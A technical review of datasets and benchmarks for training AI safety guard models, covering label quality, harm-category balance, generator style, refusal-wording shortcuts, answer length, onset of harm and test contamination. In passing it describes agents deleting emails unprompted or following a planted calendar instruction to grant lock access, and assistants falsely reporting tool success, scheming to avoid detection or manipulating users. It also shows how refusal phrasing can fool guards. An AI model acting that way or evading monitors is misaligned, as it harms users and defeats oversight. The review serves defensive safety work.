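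Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's accuracy, so safety training evidently doesn't destroy what the model knows. When accuracy falls, the main cause is the jailbreak itself. Even a high success rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate, so a team that generates harmful text can first test its method on harmless questions and reject it if accuracy falls too far.

No jailbreak made Alpaca-7B's answers worse, but the model had little expertise to begin with. Apart from the generic shoplifting advice, several answers printed in the BeaverTails paper are harmful because of their attitude or bad judgement. In one, the model offers innocent explanations for what is clearly a teacher's sexual abuse of a child, then adds that the child should tell an adult. More technical knowledge would not have fixed that reply. Ji and colleagues don't measure how specific the answers are, so these examples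 can only suggest how vague the dataset is as a whole.

A reader can usually see that Alpaca-7B's advice is generic, but an annotator without specialist training may miss a mistake in a jailbroken model's fluent technical explanation and rate the answer as more dangerous than it is.

How much the factual accuracy of a harmful text matters depends on how the text is used. Accuracy hardly applies to hate speech or harassment. A guard model should block instructions for a dangerous chemical process even when they contain errors, partly because the errors may injure someone. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model gives real help to a criminal needs answers that an expert has checked, and a "harmful" label from a crowdworker or a judge cannot replace that check.

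## Which harms and writing styles each source covers

A guard learns only from the text in its dataset, even if the labels are perfect, so that text has to cover both the relevant kinds of harm and the different ways models write about them. A dataset can cover one well and the other badly. BeaverTails, for instance, covers 14 categories of harm, but all its answers come from one model, Alpaca-7B.

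### The balance of topics in BeaverTails

Nearly half of the "unsafe" annotations in the larger version of BeaverTails involve violence or help with crime, while 1% involve child abuse. The table uses counts from *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024). Annotators can choose several categories for one answer, so the shares add up to about 169%.

| Category | "Unsafe" annotations | Share |
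|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 88,589 | 47.9% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 66,721 | 36.1% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 32,159 | 17.4% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 30,100 | 16.3% |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 26,778 | 14.5% |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 18,577 | 10.0% |
| Privacy violation | 16,517 | 8.9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 10,214 | 5.5% |
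| Sexually explicit content | 7,617 | 4.1% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws, safety | 4,243 | 2.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,920 | 2.1% |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,735 | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 2,256 | 1.2% |
| Child abuse | 1,840 | 1.0% |

Physical violence makes up less of the data than it appears to in the table. Ji and colleagues define the violence category broadly enough to include detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force, so it often overlaps with "non-violent unethical behaviour". Anyone who wants examples of threats or assaults will have to search for them within the category.

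Ji and colleagues name child abuse and animal abuse as examples of underrepresented categories. Self-harm and terrorism have even fewer annotations than animal abuse. Annotation counts overstate the number of different answers in all of these categories, because an average of about 3.3 people labelled each answer. The 1,840 annotations for child abuse may cover only about 550 different answers. Each question has about six answers, so those could come from as few as a hundred questions.

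Child abuse has few annotations for training or testing. The steering experiments used 1,500 training examples from each category they covered, which was 90% of the training annotations available for child abuse. The test split has only 176 child abuse annotations. If a guard catches 90% of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 94%, and the range is wider if some of the answers are repeats. Even a complete failure on this category would be hard to see in an overall score, because missing every example would lower the share of harmful answers caught by only about one percentage point.

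### What the older questions leave out

Many of the BeaverTails questions come from conversations that Anthropic published in 2022, when chatbots could do little except reply. Current models may also work as agents that send emails, run code or change settings, so the harm can come from an action instead of the text.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. Another agent opens a calendar entry, finds a planted instruction, and gives someone else permanent access to the user's smart lock. A guard that looks for dangerous or offensive language could easily miss both. BeaverTails contains single questions and answers, so relabelling it can't produce such examples.

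BeaverTails includes other current concerns, but a researcher can't use its labels to select only cyberattacks or only dangerous chemistry. The annotators' instructions put hacking under financial and property crime, along with pickpocketing, and put controlled chemicals in the same category as marijuana.

### Merging datasets

Mo and colleagues tried to close such gaps by combining nine existing datasets into one benchmark, GuardZoo. It has 32,460 samples, including 4,425 from BeaverTails, 9,219 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,939 from WildGuardMix. Three of the other datasets concern agents and contribute 2,564 samples in total. They relabelled every sample using the same 15 harm categories, with separate categories for agent safety and cyberattacks.

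GuardZoo is described as human-annotated, but people decided only 38% of its labels. Three models from different companies first labelled every sample. Where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, their label was kept, so any mistake they shared remains in the dataset. This settled 20,133 samples and left 12,327 for human annotators.

Of the 16,423 unsafe samples, 10,647 each belong to only one category. These include 629 about agent safety and 640 about cyberattacks, or roughly 6% each. Hate speech, discrimination and harassment together have 2,259. Child abuse has the fewest, with 70, followed by mental health crises with 132 and terrorism and organized crime with 154. The true totals are higher because the other 5,776 samples each belong to several categories, and child abuse often overlaps with others. Still, combining nine datasets evidently added few samples about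 child abuse, which most of them barely cover.

A modest number of examples may be enough when a harm has a distinctive format, as agent safety does and child abuse does not. After training on GuardZoo, a small guard model with 0.6 billion parameters reached an F1 of 80.6 on agent safety, and one of the same size that specialized in agent safety reached 94.4. The format may account for part of those scores, because records of agents at work contain tool calls and their results, which make them easy to tell from ordinary chat.

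### What generation can balance, and what it shouldn't produce

A team that generates its own text can decide how much of each harm to include. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) presents a benchmark of 33 systems for detecting harmful text, some of them guard models and others general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. The benchmark's generated answer set has 100 harmful prompt–answer pairs in each of ten categories, plus 300 harmless pairs. One category covers cyberattacks and another covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

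Equal numbers of examples per category make sense for a test, because each category's score then rests on the same amount of evidence. They may be wrong for training, where a developer might want more examples of the text its guard misclassifies most often. A hundred answers on one topic from one generator can still be repetitive.

Generation also works better for some harms than others. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their answer set because most of the prompts were statements, and the replies tended to agree with them without adding anything. BeaverTails is probably the better source for this category. It has about 30,000 annotations for hate speech, and its labels cover the question and answer together, so it can capture a reply that is harmful only because it agrees with the prompt.

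Some text shouldn't exist at all, even in a balanced dataset. Sexual material about children is the clearest case, since it is illegal in many countries and in some of them the law covers written text. Waibl and colleagues declined on ethical grounds to write prompts about harm to minors by hand, but they used a model to generate some of the prompts in that category, which also covers non-sexual ways of endangering or exploiting children. Using a model spares researchers from writing such text, but the text still exists. A team that needs a guard for sexual abuse material should leave the harmful examples to organizations with legal authority to handle them. It can safely generate the harmless examples, such as child-protection advice that the guard should allow.

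Training a guard model doesn't require working instructions for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and a leak of such instructions would be impossible to reverse. Waibl and colleagues restrict access to their answer set because it contains harmful replies, although they never checked whether the claims in it were true. Examples of privacy violations work as well with invented people as with real ones.

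### How one generator's style affected a benchmark

A generated dataset also has the writing habits of the model that wrote it. BELLS-O, for example, identified a possible effect of this on its own results and tried to remove it.

The uncensored model Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition wrote all 1,300 answers. Dolphin 2.2 70B, also uncensored, then rewrote them sentence by sentence, with an instruction to keep the original intent. Waibl and colleagues chose Dolphin 2.2 because it could preserve the meaning of long passages and wasn't one of the systems they planned to test. One researcher then read 20 pairs from each harm category, or 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs, to check that they were coherent, explicitly harmful and in the right category. The team confirmed all 300 harmless pairs by hand.

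As a side effect, the rewriting removed some of the caveats in the original answers, which could make the harm more explicit. An early version of WildGuard performed poorly on answers that comply but add a warning, so the BELLS-O answers may be easier to detect than those a guard processes in real use.

In the team's first run, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model acting as a guard, detected about 97% of the harmful samples and beat the other systems by a wide margin. This looked suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the harmful prompts, so the team added the rewriting step. They trained another model on pairs of human text and Mistral paraphrases to turn the paraphrases back into human text, then used it to rewrite the 380 prompts. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

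The three-point drop understates the effect of the rewriting, because the team changed only 380 of the prompts. The published version has 1,100 harmful prompts. If the early version had the same number, Ministral missed about 33 more after the rewriting, and its detection rate on the 380 rewritten prompts fell by about nine points.

Waibl and colleagues blame a generator fingerprint in the Mistral model's writing, which a related model could detect. The other systems' stable scores support this explanation, since rewriting that only made the prompts vaguer should have lowered every system's score.

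This evidence is thin, though, because the drop concerns one guard in one comparison, under an evaluation setup that the team later changed. The team also acknowledges that it didn't test for a fingerprint independently. It is also unclear why recognising a related model's style would make a model label text as harmful. Nobody had trained Ministral on these prompts, so it could not have learned that the Mistral-written ones were all harmful. Perhaps it just interprets a related model's wording more accurately.

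The experiment also changed prompts, so it provides little evidence about answers. Ministral still has the highest detection rate on the rewritten answers, at 96.1%, but Qwen3Guard's is nearly the same, at 95.8%. Ministral also wrongly flags 6.9% of the harmless answers, while Qwen3Guard flags none. The same uncensored Mistral model wrote both the harmful and the harmless answers, so traces of its writing that survived the rewriting could explain both of Ministral's rates. Another possible explanation is that Ministral, as a small model, labels too much text as harmful. A better test would be to have uncensored models from several families answer the same prompts, then check whether each guard does best on text from its own family.

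Even after rewriting, the model-written prompts in the finished benchmark were slightly easier to detect than the others for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points. The Mistral guards benefited no more than the other guards, so a test made entirely of generated text may slightly overstate every guard's performance.

### When different models write the safe and harmful answers

A model's distinctive writing style can do more damage in training data, because a guard model can learn to associate that style with a label. BeaverTails avoids this because one model wrote all of its answers, both safe and unsafe. Many newer datasets take most of their safe answers from aligned models, whose most obvious trait is that they refuse requests.

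*When Refusal Looks Safe* found that about half of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are refusals, and that all 10,651 of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set for a family of guard models called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

Most of these labels are probably right. But almost no answers in the data combine the wording of a refusal with harmful content, so a guard can label nearly every refusal correctly without checking the rest of the answer.

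In tests, refusal wording led guards to classify some harmful answers as harmless. Adding it to harmful answers from WildGuard's test set changed 38% of verdicts from harmful to harmless for the guard trained on WildGuardMix. Adding sentences unrelated to refusal changed fewer than 1% of that guard's verdicts. For two GuardReasoner models, refusal wording changed 16% and 22% of verdicts.

Two guards, one trained on Aegis 2.0 and the other on a dataset derived from it, did much better. Refusal wording changed about 5% of their verdicts, and the unrelated sentences changed almost as many. *When Refusal Looks Safe* links this to the varied safe answers that Ghosh and colleagues added, which should make a guard less likely to rely on stock phrases.

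This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The extra answers give a guard examples of safe replies that aren't refusals, but no examples of harmful replies with refusal wording, which WildGuardMix lacks. The guards also differ in more than their training data. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7.5 points on average, and the effect also appears in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public. A fairer test would be to train the same model on WildGuardMix twice, once with the extra safe answers and once without.

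Writing style may also reveal which answers in Aegis 2.0 are safe, and the refusal tests wouldn't detect this. Gemma wrote the added safe answers, while Mistral wrote most of the others, including the harmful ones. A guard model could learn to label any answer in Gemma's style as safe.

Another remedy, besides better data, is to suppress the parts of a guard that contribute to the shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* also identified a small set of these components in each of seven guards. Suppressing them cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

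In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute such shortcuts partly to how guards are usually trained. A typical guard learns only to predict a verdict, so it can rely on whichever feature predicts the verdict most easily. They instead trained a guard to reconstruct hidden words throughout the text it judges, which forces it to consider all the content. This guard had the best average rank across seven benchmarks outside its training data, ahead of conventional guards built on stronger models. It was also less likely to flag harmless prompts that looked unsafe.

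### Does more variety solve the problem?

One obvious way to address narrow coverage is to train on text from more sources. GuardZoo provides a partial test of this, because Mo and colleagues trained guards on seven of its nine datasets and tested them on the other two, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot. The team had relabelled all nine datasets under the same policy, so mismatches between the original labels can't explain much of the difference in results.

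| Guard | Accuracy on familiar sources | Accuracy on new sources | F1 on familiar sources | F1 on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.2 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 66.3 |

RouteGuard, the team's own system, sends each conversation to small guards that specialize in different harms. It kept the most accuracy, but its F1 fell by about 25 points, similar to the drops for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

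The fall in F1 overstates the problem because the new sources contain much more safe text, which lowers F1 even if a guard works as well as before. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that 15% to 24% of the new samples were unsafe, compared with nearly 60% of the familiar ones. But they also imply that Qwen3Guard caught at most 37% of the unsafe samples from the two new datasets, compared with more than 90% from the seven familiar ones, even though the familiar datasets include text from many different writers.

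Variety may still have helped, but Mo and colleagues didn't train comparable guards on just one or two datasets, so the size of any benefit is unknown. The large gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which were trained on the same data, suggests that the underlying model matters too.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied a more extreme case, in which the training data leaves out whole kinds of failure. They took prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, had a model answer them with a specified level of harmful intent, and used a judge to sort the answers into safe and unsafe. This gave them 85,164 training conversations. They then tested guards on seven kinds of failure that they had deliberately excluded:

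- replies to jailbreak prompts
- false claims about the use of tools
- secret use of tools
- insecure computer code
- scheming to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

The guards often missed these failures, despite the size of the training set. In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds and is labelled safe. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard labels the reply safe, apparently because it was trained only on safe tool calls. As in the refusal problem, a feature that always appeared with safe text became a sign of safety.

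Feng and colleagues supplemented the guard with detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, based on either how improbable the text is under a language model or how far its activations are from those of the training examples. With thresholds set so that familiar safe conversations rarely triggered false alarms, the combination raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. This was a bigger gain than they got from a guard 20 times as large.

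When the training text covers too few styles, the added detectors can flag harmless text simply because it is unfamiliar. To measure this, Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding harmless examples that set off the detectors to the training data, so that the detectors learn to accept them.

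## Answer length and where the harm begins

Length is one of the simplest ways new text can differ from a guard's training data. Answers in the smaller version of BeaverTails average 61.38 words, or about three or four sentences, while newer models write much longer answers. The 512-token cap on the BeaverTails answers left room for roughly 380 words, so it can't have affected many of them.

### How long the answers are

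The table includes two newer collections for comparison. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents FineHarm, a dataset of WildGuardMix answers and new answers from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that Qwen3-8B gave to WildGuard prompts. The table also includes the answers that Huang and colleagues collected from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and from GPT-4. Figures marked "about" are converted from tokens at the usual rough rate of three English words to four tokens.

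| Answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k, safe and harmful together | 61 |
| Huang and colleagues, harmful | about 135 to 200, depending on topic |
| Huang and colleagues, safe | about 11 to 16, depending on topic |
| FineHarm, harmful answers to harmful prompts | 416 |
| FineHarm, safe answers to harmful prompts | 163 |
| FineHarm, safe answers to harmless prompts | 248 |
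| Qwen3-8B, mostly safe | about 540 |

The average harmful answer in FineHarm is nearly seven times as long as the average BeaverTails answer, and would have exceeded the BeaverTails cap. Small differences in the table mean little, partly because Ji and colleagues used a counting rule that treats "don't" as two words, but this gap is far too large for that to matter. A guard trained only on BeaverTails will have been trained on very little text beyond the first hundred words of an answer.

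### When length gives away the label

A classifier can score well on data as lopsided as Huang and colleagues' by counting words. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe answers, and that 90% of the harmful answers but only 10% of the safe ones run past 100 words. A rule that labels every answer over 100 words harmful and the rest safe would get 1,800 of the 2,000 right. If a chatbot answers 70% of ordinary questions in more than 100 words, the same rule would flag 70% of its harmless replies.

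Now suppose that one model answers every prompt several times, and the team keeps one safe and one harmful answer to each. Because both answers come from the same model and prompt, they should differ less in length. Perhaps 60% of the harmful answers and 50% of the safe ones now exceed 100 words. The rule's accuracy drops to 55%, so a guard needs a more reliable feature than length to tell them apart.

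Matching doesn't fully remove the problem, because the same model can refuse in a sentence and comply in a page. The length of a safe answer depends heavily on what the team asks for. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for safe answers that explain why a request is harmful, as training data for lasting safety behaviour. At first, the answers mostly didn't include the explanation. They averaged 36 words, and 94% opened with a stock refusal. After the team weakened the model's tendency to refuse, the average rose to 117 words and almost none opened that way. The first set would be about a twelfth as long as harmful answers of FineHarm's length, and the second more than a quarter as long.

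Harmful answers can also be the shorter ones. If a team took its harmful answers from BeaverTails and its safe ones from Qwen3-8B, the safe answers would be about nine times as long, and a guard could learn to treat short answers as harmful.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a single feature, such as length, separates harmful answers from safe ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher on that feature than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three harmful answers have 40, 150 and 300 words and three safe ones have 20, 60 and 200, the harmful answer is longer in six of the nine possible pairings, so length has an AUROC of 0.67.

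Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to detect from a model's weights whether somebody had fine-tuned it on harmful answers. They measured the effect of answer length because they had to rule it out as the explanation. They fine-tuned models from four families on sets of 100 examples. The harmful answers came from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the harmless ones from collections of chat, mathematics and programming.

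Average answer length in the training set alone separated models trained on 5% harmful answers from models trained on none with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70, rising to 0.67 to 0.79 at 10% harmful answers. Bao and colleagues' score, computed from the weights, reached at least 0.98 in both cases, so length doesn't explain their result.

These figures describe whole training sets, and the AUROC for single answers could be quite different. They are also imprecise, because with ten models in each group, an AUROC of 0.63 could easily arise by chance. The higher values at 10% make a real effect more likely. Such an effect would be notable because 90 of the 100 answers in each of those sets were harmless.

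### Long safe answers and false alarms

A guard that reads an answer while a model is still writing it can't use total length as a clue, because the answer isn't finished. Length can still cause trouble in another way.

TRACE, the detector that Garg and colleagues built, reads a model's activations after each token and estimates the probability *q* that the answer has just become harmful. It combines these estimates into a running risk:

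R = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₜ)

The running risk can never fall as an answer gets longer. Suppose the detector gives every token of a harmless answer a risk of 0.05% (an invented figure). The running risk is about 5% after 100 tokens and 39% after 1,000. It passes 50% at token 1,386, and the detector flags the answer even though it has found nothing suspicious in it.

Garg and colleagues checked for this by dividing the safe test answers into five equal groups by length, then doing the same with the harmful ones. They did so for three models and two sets of prompts, with thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at or below 5% on separate validation data. On the prompts from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, most false alarms fell on the longest fifth of the safe answers. The same was true of Kelp, an earlier detector that uses the highest score so far, which can't fall either. The WildGuard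 prompts showed no such consistent pattern.

The running score is one plausible cause. Another is that the longest safe answers go into more detail about dangerous subjects, which would make them harder to judge at any length. The WildGuard results suggest that the score isn't the only cause, because it works the same way on both sets of prompts. Each group contains only about 90 to 125 safe S-Eval answers, so a few false alarms can noticeably change its false-alarm rate. Whatever the cause, an overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate on long answers, which are often the ones where users lose most if a guard cuts them off.

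### HaloGuard 2.0: a guard that judged the prompt

Where harm begins in an answer can mislead a guard even more than the answer's length does. The fullest account is the technical report on HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin et al., Astroware AI, 2026). After each new token, HaloGuard 2.0 estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. The released version stops the answer when this probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row.

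The first training corpus contained 478,532 answers from several models. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers, 141,599 (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. Models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering at once, so text collected from uncensored models will probably show a similar pattern. Such text gives a guard almost no training examples in which an answer changes from safe to harmful.

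To test whether the guard's output depended on the answers, the team generated 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, a safe answer, and an unsafe answer in which the harm begins partway through.

| What the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 40.4% |
| Only the safe answer | 0% |

A guard that looked only at the prompt would give both answers in a pair the same verdict, so it would get no pairs right and 50% of individual answers right. This guard did only slightly better, judging 57% of individual answers correctly.

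The zero in the last row is better evidence that the guard used the answers than that it ignored them. Lenin and colleagues conclude the opposite because they expect a guard that used the answers to sometimes flag only the safe one in a pair. But if the guard had ignored the answers and its verdicts had differed within a pair only by chance, it would have flagged only the safe answer about as often as only the unsafe one. Instead, it flagged only the unsafe answer in about 46 pairs and only the safe answer in none. The guard evidently picked up something from the answers, but the prompt usually had more influence on its verdict.

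The timing supports their conclusion more strongly. On the unsafe answers, the first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm began. In a later, intermediate version, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens, before an answer could contain much.

Harm that begins early in the answer is probably not the only cause. At least 45% of the answers to harmful prompts in the first corpus were safe, so a guard that judged only the prompt would have made many mistakes during training. The guard may have combined the prompt with the answer's opening words, since most refusals are recognisable from their first few words.

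### What changed between the two versions

About half of the 106,043 answers in the second corpus are unsafe. Of the unsafe answers, 51.2% start with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal, and turn harmful later. Each safe answer has an unsafe counterpart that answers the same prompt in similar vocabulary and at similar length.

In an earlier attempt, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe counterparts. False alarms halved, but the share of harmful text the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat whole topics as safe.

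The table shows where the rise in the average F1 (the *macro F1*) from 72.8 to 83.6 came from.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 | 96.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 | 81.7 | 28.5% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 72.3 | 83.0 | 26.0% | 18.3% | 32.5% | 19.4% |
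| XSTest | 68.0 | 85.4 | 14.1% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 27.7% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | 58.9 | 71.9 | 14.1% | 4.9% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

The largest gains are on XSTest and WildGuard, where most answers are safe but many prompts sound harmful. A guard that stopped judging answers by their prompts should improve most on these sets. On WildGuard, though, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, and the guard missed slightly more harmful answers than before.

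Later onsets can't explain all of the improvement, because the second corpus also targeted other weaknesses, including very short answers, everyday crimes, and innocent uses of alarming words, such as "shoot" in photography. The team chose these targets partly by studying the guard's mistakes on the same six test sets, which may have tailored the new text to the tests. They also chose new alarm thresholds on those sets, but this had little effect, since the average was still 83.3 when they chose thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

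The most important other change was in the training method. In an earlier round, the team fine-tuned the first guard on the new text alone, and its average fell from 72.8 to 69.1. Training a guard from scratch on both corpora gave 70.7. The large gain appeared only when the team averaged the weights of the original guard and the fine-tuned copy. According to Lenin and colleagues, the copy had learned to read the answers, but its scores were bunched too closely for any single threshold to separate safe from unsafe text well, and averaging the weights spread the scores out again.

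It also undid part of the correction. In another comparison from that round, the fine-tuned copy alone had a recall of 72.6% on the late-onset test and an average F1 of 76.3. The averaged guard had a higher F1, 81.0, but its recall was 47.6%, so it was much worse at catching harm that begins partway through an answer. A developer who wants to stop such answers early might reasonably prefer the fine-tuned copy.

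### Checks for a dataset builder

The easiest check is a length-only baseline, which measures the AUROC of word count as a predictor of harm. A builder can compute it for the whole dataset and for each category of harm, because opposite biases in two categories can cancel out in the total. An AUROC of 0.3 shows as strong a bias as 0.7, but means that the harmful answers tend to be shorter. The builder can reduce the bias by dropping or replacing answers until the lengths of the harmful and harmless answers overlap. In BeaverTails-30k the choice of answers is limited, because three quarters of the prompts have only three.

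The builder can use matched pairs to test the guard after training, and a few hundred are enough to reveal a failure as large as HaloGuard's. The results are easier to interpret if the builder reports all four outcomes, because flagging both answers and flagging neither need different fixes. A pair score will also look low next to ordinary accuracy, since a guard that judges 80% of answers correctly, with independent errors, gets only 64% of pairs right.

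The pair test can mislead if the guard has learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. In one early HaloGuard corpus, different models wrote the safe and unsafe answers. Training on it raised the pair score from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on the six test sets rose by only 0.16 points. A team that ran only the pair test would have thought the problem was solved. Having the test pairs written by a model that wrote none of the training data would reduce this risk.

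Results by length group show whether errors are concentrated among the shortest or longest answers. Builders should divide safe and harmful answers into length groups separately, as Garg and colleagues did. If they group all the answers together and the harmful ones are longer, the longest group may contain too few safe answers to measure false alarms. Even with separate grouping, a group of 100 safe answers with a 5% false-alarm rate gives only five false alarms to compare.

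The last check is to count how many harmful answers are harmful from the first token. Nobody has established what share is right. The share is half in HaloGuard's second corpus, but that reflects how the team generated the corpus, and real failures may look different. Reporting a guard's results separately for early and late onsets of harm avoids having to guess the right share.

### How to label the onset

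BeaverTails doesn't mark where the harm begins, so anyone who wants those labels has to add them or generate new text. Existing projects have done this in several ways.

| Method | Used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge quotes the first harmful passage, and software finds it in the answer | HaloGuard's first corpus | Depends on the judge |
| A model writes the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately | HaloGuard's second corpus | The join may look unnatural |
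| A model continues the answer from each point, and a guard finds where most continuations become unsafe | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Takes many generations, and measures what is likely to follow |
| A model labels each sentence, and a rule then labels the words | FineHarm | The word labels are crude |

Once a builder has an onset, they label every token before it safe and every token from it onwards unsafe. Lenin and colleagues also gave the 16 tokens on either side of the onset extra weight in training, so that the guard would learn when to flag an answer. They left out answers that two judges labelled differently. That is sensible for training, but it removes the cases where the boundary between discussion and usable instructions is hardest to place.

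FineHarm marks individual words instead of a single starting point. A model first labelled each sentence. Li and colleagues then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful and left out words such as prepositions, having found two more sophisticated methods unreliable. An ordinary word like "water" therefore counts as harmful in one sentence and safe in another. The sentence labels are probably more useful than the word labels. By the sentence labels, only 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts are themselves harmful.

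Li and colleagues trained a monitor on these labels that reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of each answer. An early verdict is useful if it is based on the answer, but the monitor also reads the prompt. In FineHarm, labelling each answer by whether its prompt was harmful would be correct for 79% of answers. The monitor does much better than that, so it must use the answers too, but some of its speed may come from the shortcut that misled HaloGuard. Testing the monitor on matched pairs would show how much of its speed comes from that shortcut.

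Some detectors are trained without onset labels. TRACE learns only from whether the completed answer was harmful, so its alarms don't locate the start of the harm, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. Kelp's training treats the first ten tokens as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. Treating the first ten tokens as safe would be wrong for almost every harmful answer in HaloGuard's first corpus.

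### What cutting an answer short does to its label

Most training software cuts off text beyond a maximum length. If an answer has 700 tokens and the harm begins at token 600, cutting it at 512 leaves only safe text with a "harmful" label. The opposite error is rare, because the opening of a safe answer is usually safe too. A guard trained on these mislabelled examples learns to flag harmless introductions. In a test set, a guard that correctly passes the shortened text is scored as having missed a harmful answer.

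Truncation hardly matters for BeaverTails, where the average answer has about 80 tokens, but it matters much more for newer text. The average harmful answer in FineHarm has roughly 550 tokens, so a limit of 512 would cut into many of them. Lenin and colleagues used a limit of 2,048 tokens and excluded an unsafe answer from training if the harmful part had been cut off. In use, their guard reads a long answer in two overlapping windows, one from the start and one from the end, which roughly doubles the length it can cover.

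Cutting answers short can also make a model look safer than it is. Garg and colleagues tested a way of steering models away from harmful answers. They let the models write up to 2,048 tokens but shortened each answer to 512 before a judge assessed it, so any harm that began later went uncounted. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, when they compared models trained on different kinds of safe answer. A Llama Guard model rated 35.6% of answers unsafe for the model trained on explanations and 44.6% for one trained on fixed refusals. But the explanations in the training data averaged 117 words. If the trained model wrote at similar length, the judge assessed only about two-thirds of a typical answer, and the limit would have favoured a model that explains first and complies afterwards.

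The simplest precaution is to cut the answers before labelling them, so that the labeller reads exactly the text the guard will receive. If a dataset already has labels and records where the harm begins in each harmful answer, the builder can automatically relabel as safe, or drop, any answer cut before that point. Without those positions, somebody has to judge every shortened answer again.

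## Contamination of training data and test sets

Harmful text can end up in the wrong training run in three ways. A guard may have trained on examples later used to test it, so its score partly measures memory. A developer may accidentally train a model on harmful answers, which the model may start to imitate. And harmful text that researchers post online may end up in the training data of later models, because developers collect much of that data from the web.

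Leakage of test items into training data is mainly a problem for old public collections such as BeaverTails. Developers are more likely to train on harmful answers by accident when they use large generated datasets, because nobody reads most of the text. Releasing either kind of dataset on the web is a concern, but harmful answers from a capable model could do more damage there than the Alpaca-7B answers in BeaverTails.

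### Splitting by answer leaks the prompts

BeaverTails has been public since 2023, and developers have trained guards on it both directly and through merged datasets such as GuardZoo. Testing one of those guards on BeaverTails is fair only if the test uses a part of the dataset that the guard was not trained on. Because each prompt has several answers, a careless split can easily put the same prompt in both the training and test sets.

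Suppose every prompt has three answers, and a researcher moves a random tenth of the prompt-answer pairs into a test set. A test pair's prompt is new to the guard only if the other two answers to that prompt also landed in the test set, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For the other 99% of test pairs, the guard has already trained on the same prompt with a different answer. In BeaverTails-30k, three quarters of the prompts have three answers and the rest have at least six, so with a random split by pair, the guard would have already seen the prompts of about 99.4% of test pairs.

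The larger version carries a further risk because it has one row for each annotation. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) describes its BeaverTails data as about 301,000 training prompts and 33,400 test prompts, but the dataset has only 16,851 prompts, and the two figures add up to the number of annotations. If annotations are split at random, copies of the same answer can end up in both the training and test sets. With a 90/10 split like this one, an answer with three annotations has a 99% chance of appearing in the training set whenever one of its rows is in the test set.

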